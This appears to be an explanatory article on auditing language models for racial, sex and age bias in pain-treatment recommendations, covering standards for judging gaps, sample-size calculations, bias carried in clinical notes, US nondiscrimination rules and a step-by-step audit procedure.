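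A model that treats racial groups equally in one task may not do so in another, and it may still treat patients differently based on other labels. Young and Matthews describe a test by Akhras and colleagues in which experts found bias in a third of GPT-4o's answers to palliative care questions designed to provoke it. They also describe an emergency triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, in which race, language and insurance caused no harmful changes in priority, but homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history did. Omar's audit also found larger effects for housing than for race. An audit limited to race and sex would miss such effects, even though homelessness affects some racial groups more than others.

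## When is a model's difference between patients unjustified?

A language model may recommend an opioid for one patient and not for another whose written case is otherwise identical. Whether that difference is a fault depends on the standard the auditor applies. There are three main candidates:

- Under the same-answer standard, the recommendation should not change when only the patient's identity changes.
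- Under the guideline standard, the recommendation should match what clinical guidance advises for that patient.
- Under the clinician standard, the model's gap between groups should be no wider than the gap among human clinicians.

### Testing the standards on three cases

Suppose two prompts describe the same 45-year-old man with a broken thigh bone, except that he is white in one and Black in the other. Race has no bearing on how much the fracture hurts or which dose is safe, so any reliable difference between the answers is unjustified, as the same-answer standard directly implies.

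The guideline standard can miss an unjustified difference, because guidance often allows more than one answer. Suppose the guidance for a severe fracture accepts either 0.5 mg or 1 mg of intravenous hydromorphone. A model that always recommended 1 mg for white patients and 0.5 mg for Black patients would be choosing the dose by race, even though each answer was acceptable.

Under the clinician standard, whether a model's gap is justified depends on which study the auditor picks. At the Atlanta hospital Todd studied, Black patients with fractures went without pain medicine 17 percentage points more often than white patients. In Jehle's records from 2021–2023, the two groups got opioids almost equally often. An auditor using the Atlanta figures would therefore accept a large gap in a model that an auditor using Jehle's records would reject.

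Giving an 85-year-old and a 40-year-old the same dose of morphine for pain after surgery would be a mistake. Mercadante recommends 30% to 50% less morphine for older patients, so if the younger patient starts with 5 mg, the older one should start with about 2.5 to 3.5 mg. A model that recommended these different doses would count as biased under the same-answer standard but not under the guideline standard. A model that offered the older patient nothing would still fail the guideline standard.

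Changing only the age in a prompt also changes what the rest of the case means. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, a common estimate of kidney function, uses age, sex, weight and the level of creatinine in the blood. For a 70 kg man with a creatinine of 1 mg/dL, it gives about 97 mL a minute at age 40 and 53 at age 85, so the same test result corresponds to much lower estimated kidney function in the older man.

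Clinicians' treatment of older patients is also a poor benchmark for a model. In Moss's study, older adults with a broken limb waited almost twice as long for pain medicine as younger adults. A model whose advice led to the same delay would be no worse than clinicians, but nothing about aging justifies the delay.

A vague complaint is harder to judge. Suppose a 24-year-old has sudden, severe pain in the back and legs, with no injury, and the note contains little else. Sickle cell disease can cause this pain, and in the United States it is far more common among Black people than white people. To use invented numbers, say the disease affects 1 in 400 Black patients and 1 in 50,000 white patients, and people who have it are 100 times as likely as others to arrive with this kind of pain. This patient would then have about a 20% chance of having the disease if Black and about a 0.2% chance if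 white.

That difference could justify suggesting a blood test for only one of the patients, but not a lower pain rating or less pain relief while they wait for the result. An auditor should therefore score diagnosis and treatment separately, because the same-answer standard is too strict for diagnosis but mostly right for treatment. The clinician standard would again be too lenient, since in Singhal's national data Black patients with back pain had little more than half white patients' odds of getting an opioid in the emergency department.

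Race is a crude guide even for diagnosing sickle cell disease. Most American adults with the disease know they have it, so asking patients is quicker and more accurate than guessing from race, and a model that relies on race may miss the disease in a white patient. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) still allows some use of race, and offers criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable.

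Once the note records whether the patient has the disease, race adds nothing to the diagnosis and the same-answer standard applies fully. One of Young and Matthews's six new cases was a 24-year-old in a sickle cell crisis, and leaving it out changed none of their conclusions about the four models in the first part of their study.

### What the clinical record can and cannot do

Clinical studies can still help an auditor predict the direction of a gap. Young and Matthews expected non-white names to lead to lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids. They made no prediction about sex because they considered the human evidence less consistent.

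Predicting a gap in advance reduces the risk of false alarms, because the auditor tests one gap instead of many. With seven comparisons, the correction that Young and Matthews applied within each model requires a p-value below about 0.007 for the strongest result, whereas a single planned comparison requires one below 0.05. Young and Matthews lost most of this benefit because they finalized their predictions after seeing the first results.

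The clinical record also suggests how small a gap an audit should be able to detect, and developers can learn from it that past prescriptions may contain bias. But a model's difference between patients isn't justified just because it matches the difference in that record. If doctors had no good reason to treat two groups differently, the same difference in a model is also unjustified.

A model that shows the same gap as doctors may be more biased than they are. In Chen's study, men got opioids more often than women partly because more of the men had kidney stones or other urgent conditions. An audit gives the model cases that differ only in the patient's sex, so a gap of the same size would come entirely from that difference.

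Disparities in the clinical record also don't make it fair for a model to reverse them. Suppose doctors give opioids to 40% of white patients and 30% of Black patients in the same pain, while a model recommends them for 30% of white patients and 40% of Black patients. If the doctors decide for half of the patients in each group and follow the model for the other half, the overall rate is 35% for both groups. But race still affected treatment in both halves, and a white patient who needed an opioid and didn't get one isn't helped by another doctor having denied one to a Black patient who also needed it.

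### Why training on past prescriptions reproduces the gap

Suppose a hospital's records contain equal numbers of white and Black patients with identical notes, and doctors gave an opioid to 50% of the white patients and 40% of the Black patients. A developer trains a model to predict, from the note and the patient's race, whether each patient got an opioid. The developer scores each prediction by its squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an opioid, 0 for none).

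If the model predicts 45% for everybody, its average error is 0.2475. If it predicts 50% for white patients and 40% for Black patients, the average error falls to 0.2450, so training pushes the model to copy the racial gap. The improvement is only about 1%, but training consists of many small adjustments that reduce the error. The error would be the same whether doctors had a good medical reason for the gap or trusted Black patients less.

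Deleting race from the records helps only partly, because names, language and neighborhood can stand in for it. Young and Matthews cite a study of nine models in which the wording of résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity after researchers had removed identifying details.

Past prescriptions affect general-purpose language models less directly, because these models learn from many kinds of text and then get further training. The risk of copying gaps in prescribing is greater if a hospital trains a model on its own doctors' orders. If a hospital tests a tool by how well it predicts doctors' past decisions there, a tool that copies those gaps can also score better than one that treats patients equally.

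### How small a gap can an audit detect?

An equivalence margin is the largest difference that auditors agree in advance to treat as no difference. Young and Matthews used a margin of 10 percentage points for opioid offers. They counted a difference as equivalent to zero if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 comparisons met this test. With a margin of 5 points, only 170 did.

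A model could reproduce the adjusted gap from either Chen's or Ly's study and still fall within the 10-point margin. Chen found an 11-point gap between women and men, which shrank to about 8 points after adjustment, and Ly found a 1.5-point gap between Black and white patients of the same doctor. If a tool advised on 10,000 Black patients a year, a 1.5-point gap would mean 150 fewer opioid recommendations than for the same number of white patients, and a 10-point gap would mean 1,000 fewer.

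Detecting smaller gaps takes many more cases. The formula in Young and Matthews' audit is:

smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of independent cases, and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between paired answers. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

Each pair consists of the model's answers for two patients with the same case. The difference is 1 if only the first patient gets an opioid, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the answers agree. If 8% of pairs differ, half in each direction, *s* is the square root of 0.08, or about 0.28. The table shows how many cases the formula then requires.

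| Gap to detect | Where the figure comes from | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | Chen, women and men, before adjustment | 52 |
| 10 points | The audit's main margin | 63 |
| 8 points | Chen, after adjustment | 98 |
| 5 points | The audit's tighter margin | 251 |
| 1.5 points | Ly, Black and white patients of the same doctor | about 2,800 |

These figures are minimums. A real gap of 10 points requires at least 10% of pairs to differ, which is more than the 8% assumed here. If the real gap added to the 8% of random changes, the audit would need about 130 cases to detect a gap of 10 points and about 3,300 to detect one of 1.5 points.

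Running the same case repeatedly averages out random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't add independent cases or show how the model would treat a different complaint. On the six new cases, Young and Matthews' case-level test could not produce a p-value below 0.031, because six differences have only 64 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. No result on those cases could have remained significant after their correction for seven comparisons, however many times each model answered.

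Gaps from clinical studies also don't carry over directly to a model, because the base rates differ. Ly's doctors prescribed an opioid to 11.5% of their white patients. Suppose a model offers one to 80% of white patients. The equivalent of Ly's gap could be any of these:

- 1.5 points, if the auditor keeps the absolute gap the same.
- About 2.7 points, if the auditor keeps the odds ratio of 0.85.
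- About 10 points, if the auditor keeps the relative difference of 13%.

The number of cases needed ranges from about 2,800 for the absolute gap to about 60 for the relative difference, so the auditor should choose the scale before seeing any results. The patients also differ, since Ly studied older people with new back pain and Chen studied emergency patients with abdominal pain, while many Q-Pain cases involve cancer or recent surgery.

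### Bias in the notes

Holding the case fixed removes confounding, but it also hides any bias already in the notes. Doctors and nurses may write that one patient "reports" severe pain and another "claims" it. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which stigmatizing language moved models toward less aggressive treatment, and stronger language moved them further.

Suppose 10% of white patients' notes and 30% of Black patients' notes contain a phrase that casts doubt on the patient's pain. Regardless of race, a model recommends an opioid for 40% of patients with notes containing such a phrase and 60% of other patients. An audit that changes only the patient's race will find no gap, but in actual use the model will recommend an opioid for 58% of white patients and 54% of Black patients.

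Leavitt provides a way to describe both results. His main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. A researcher can find the all-else-equal effect by comparing the decisions for a Black and a white suspect arrested in the same neighborhood. Comparing suspects each arrested in a neighborhood typical of their group gives what Leavitt calls the all-else-within-race effect, in which traits linked to race vary along with it.

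For the pain model, the two effects are:

- All else equal = the average of [rate for Black patients − rate for white patients] over one shared mix of notes.
- All else within race = the average rate for Black patients over Black patients' notes − the average rate for white patients over white patients' notes.

In the example, the all-else-equal effect is zero and the within-race effect is −4 percentage points. Leavitt argues that both are causal effects, that a single randomized experiment can estimate both, and that the choice between them depends on the question being asked, not on statistics. An auditor who wants to know whether the word "Black" changes the model's output needs the all-else-equal effect. A hospital that wants to know whether its Black patients will get fewer opioids should also let the notes vary.

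The hospital would not want everything to vary, since Black and white patients may have different injuries. Leavitt's framework includes mixtures that hold some traits fixed and let others vary. For pain treatment, a sensible mixture would hold the diagnosis and vital signs fixed but let the wording of the notes, triage rating and insurance vary. Researchers make the same choice when they decide which factors are allowable reasons for a gap.

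The auditor can estimate both effects from the same set of answers. The example has only four kinds of prompt, since the patient is either Black or white and the note is either neutral or doubtful. The auditor tests all four and then weights the answers by how often each group's notes contain doubtful phrases, which can be measured in real clinical records.

An audit can change a label such as "Black" and leave every other word the same. Changing a first name instead may also suggest a different income, age or religion. Leavitt notes that such a cue can change several perceptions at once, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Audits that use names may get different results from audits that state race, even if both are sound, because they measure different effects.

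### What US rules require

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that get federal money. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, applies this ban to clinical tools. Hospitals and other covered organizations must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors measuring any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

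The law firm McDermott's guide *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the rule's definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, but excludes tools for jobs such as scheduling. A language model that recommends pain treatment would very probably count. The rule sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups. It also doesn't ban every use of age or sex, so a lower dose for an older patient with weak kidneys is not automatically discrimination.

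In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity, but not the rule on decision tools. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the remaining provisions are still in force.

Two other changes in 2026 weakened the protections around that rule. In July, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that those regulations had covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The change matters most for bias that comes through the notes, because that bias can make a tool's results unequal even when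 the tool doesn't respond to race itself. The effect on enforcement of the separate rule on decision tools is less clear.

The other change is to what software developers must disclose. Since January 2025, certified health record software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, known risks and performance. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, described this information as helpful for complying with the nondiscrimination rule. On December 28, a rule completed in October 2026 will remove the disclosure requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from the physician's blog Nonalgorithmic. Hospitals will still have to look for discrimination, but to get this information they will need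 to ask for it in their contracts.

### A procedure for judging a difference

1. Before the test, list the parts of the answer that may change with the patient, the medical reason for each and the range allowed. For example, an 85-year-old's first dose of morphine may be 30% to 50% lower, but the model should still offer pain relief.
2. Decide which effect to measure. Hold the whole case fixed to test the model's response to identity, and let the notes vary to test what will happen in a particular hospital.
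3. Choose a margin based on the harm that a gap of that size would do, using clinical studies of similar patients as a guide. Then calculate how many independent cases the audit needs.
4. Run identical prompts several times to measure the noise floor. Then change the patient's identity, using several names per group if names are the cue.
5. Look at the confidence interval for the gap. If it includes both zero and gaps larger than the margin, the audit is inconclusive and needs more cases.
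6. If there is a reliable gap, check it against the reasons listed in step 1. If none applies, the gap is unjustified, whichever group it favors and however clinicians behave. The margin determines only how urgent it is to fix.
7. Compare each group's answers with clinical guidance to find out who is getting the wrong treatment. The remedy may be to raise one group's rate, lower the other's, or change both.
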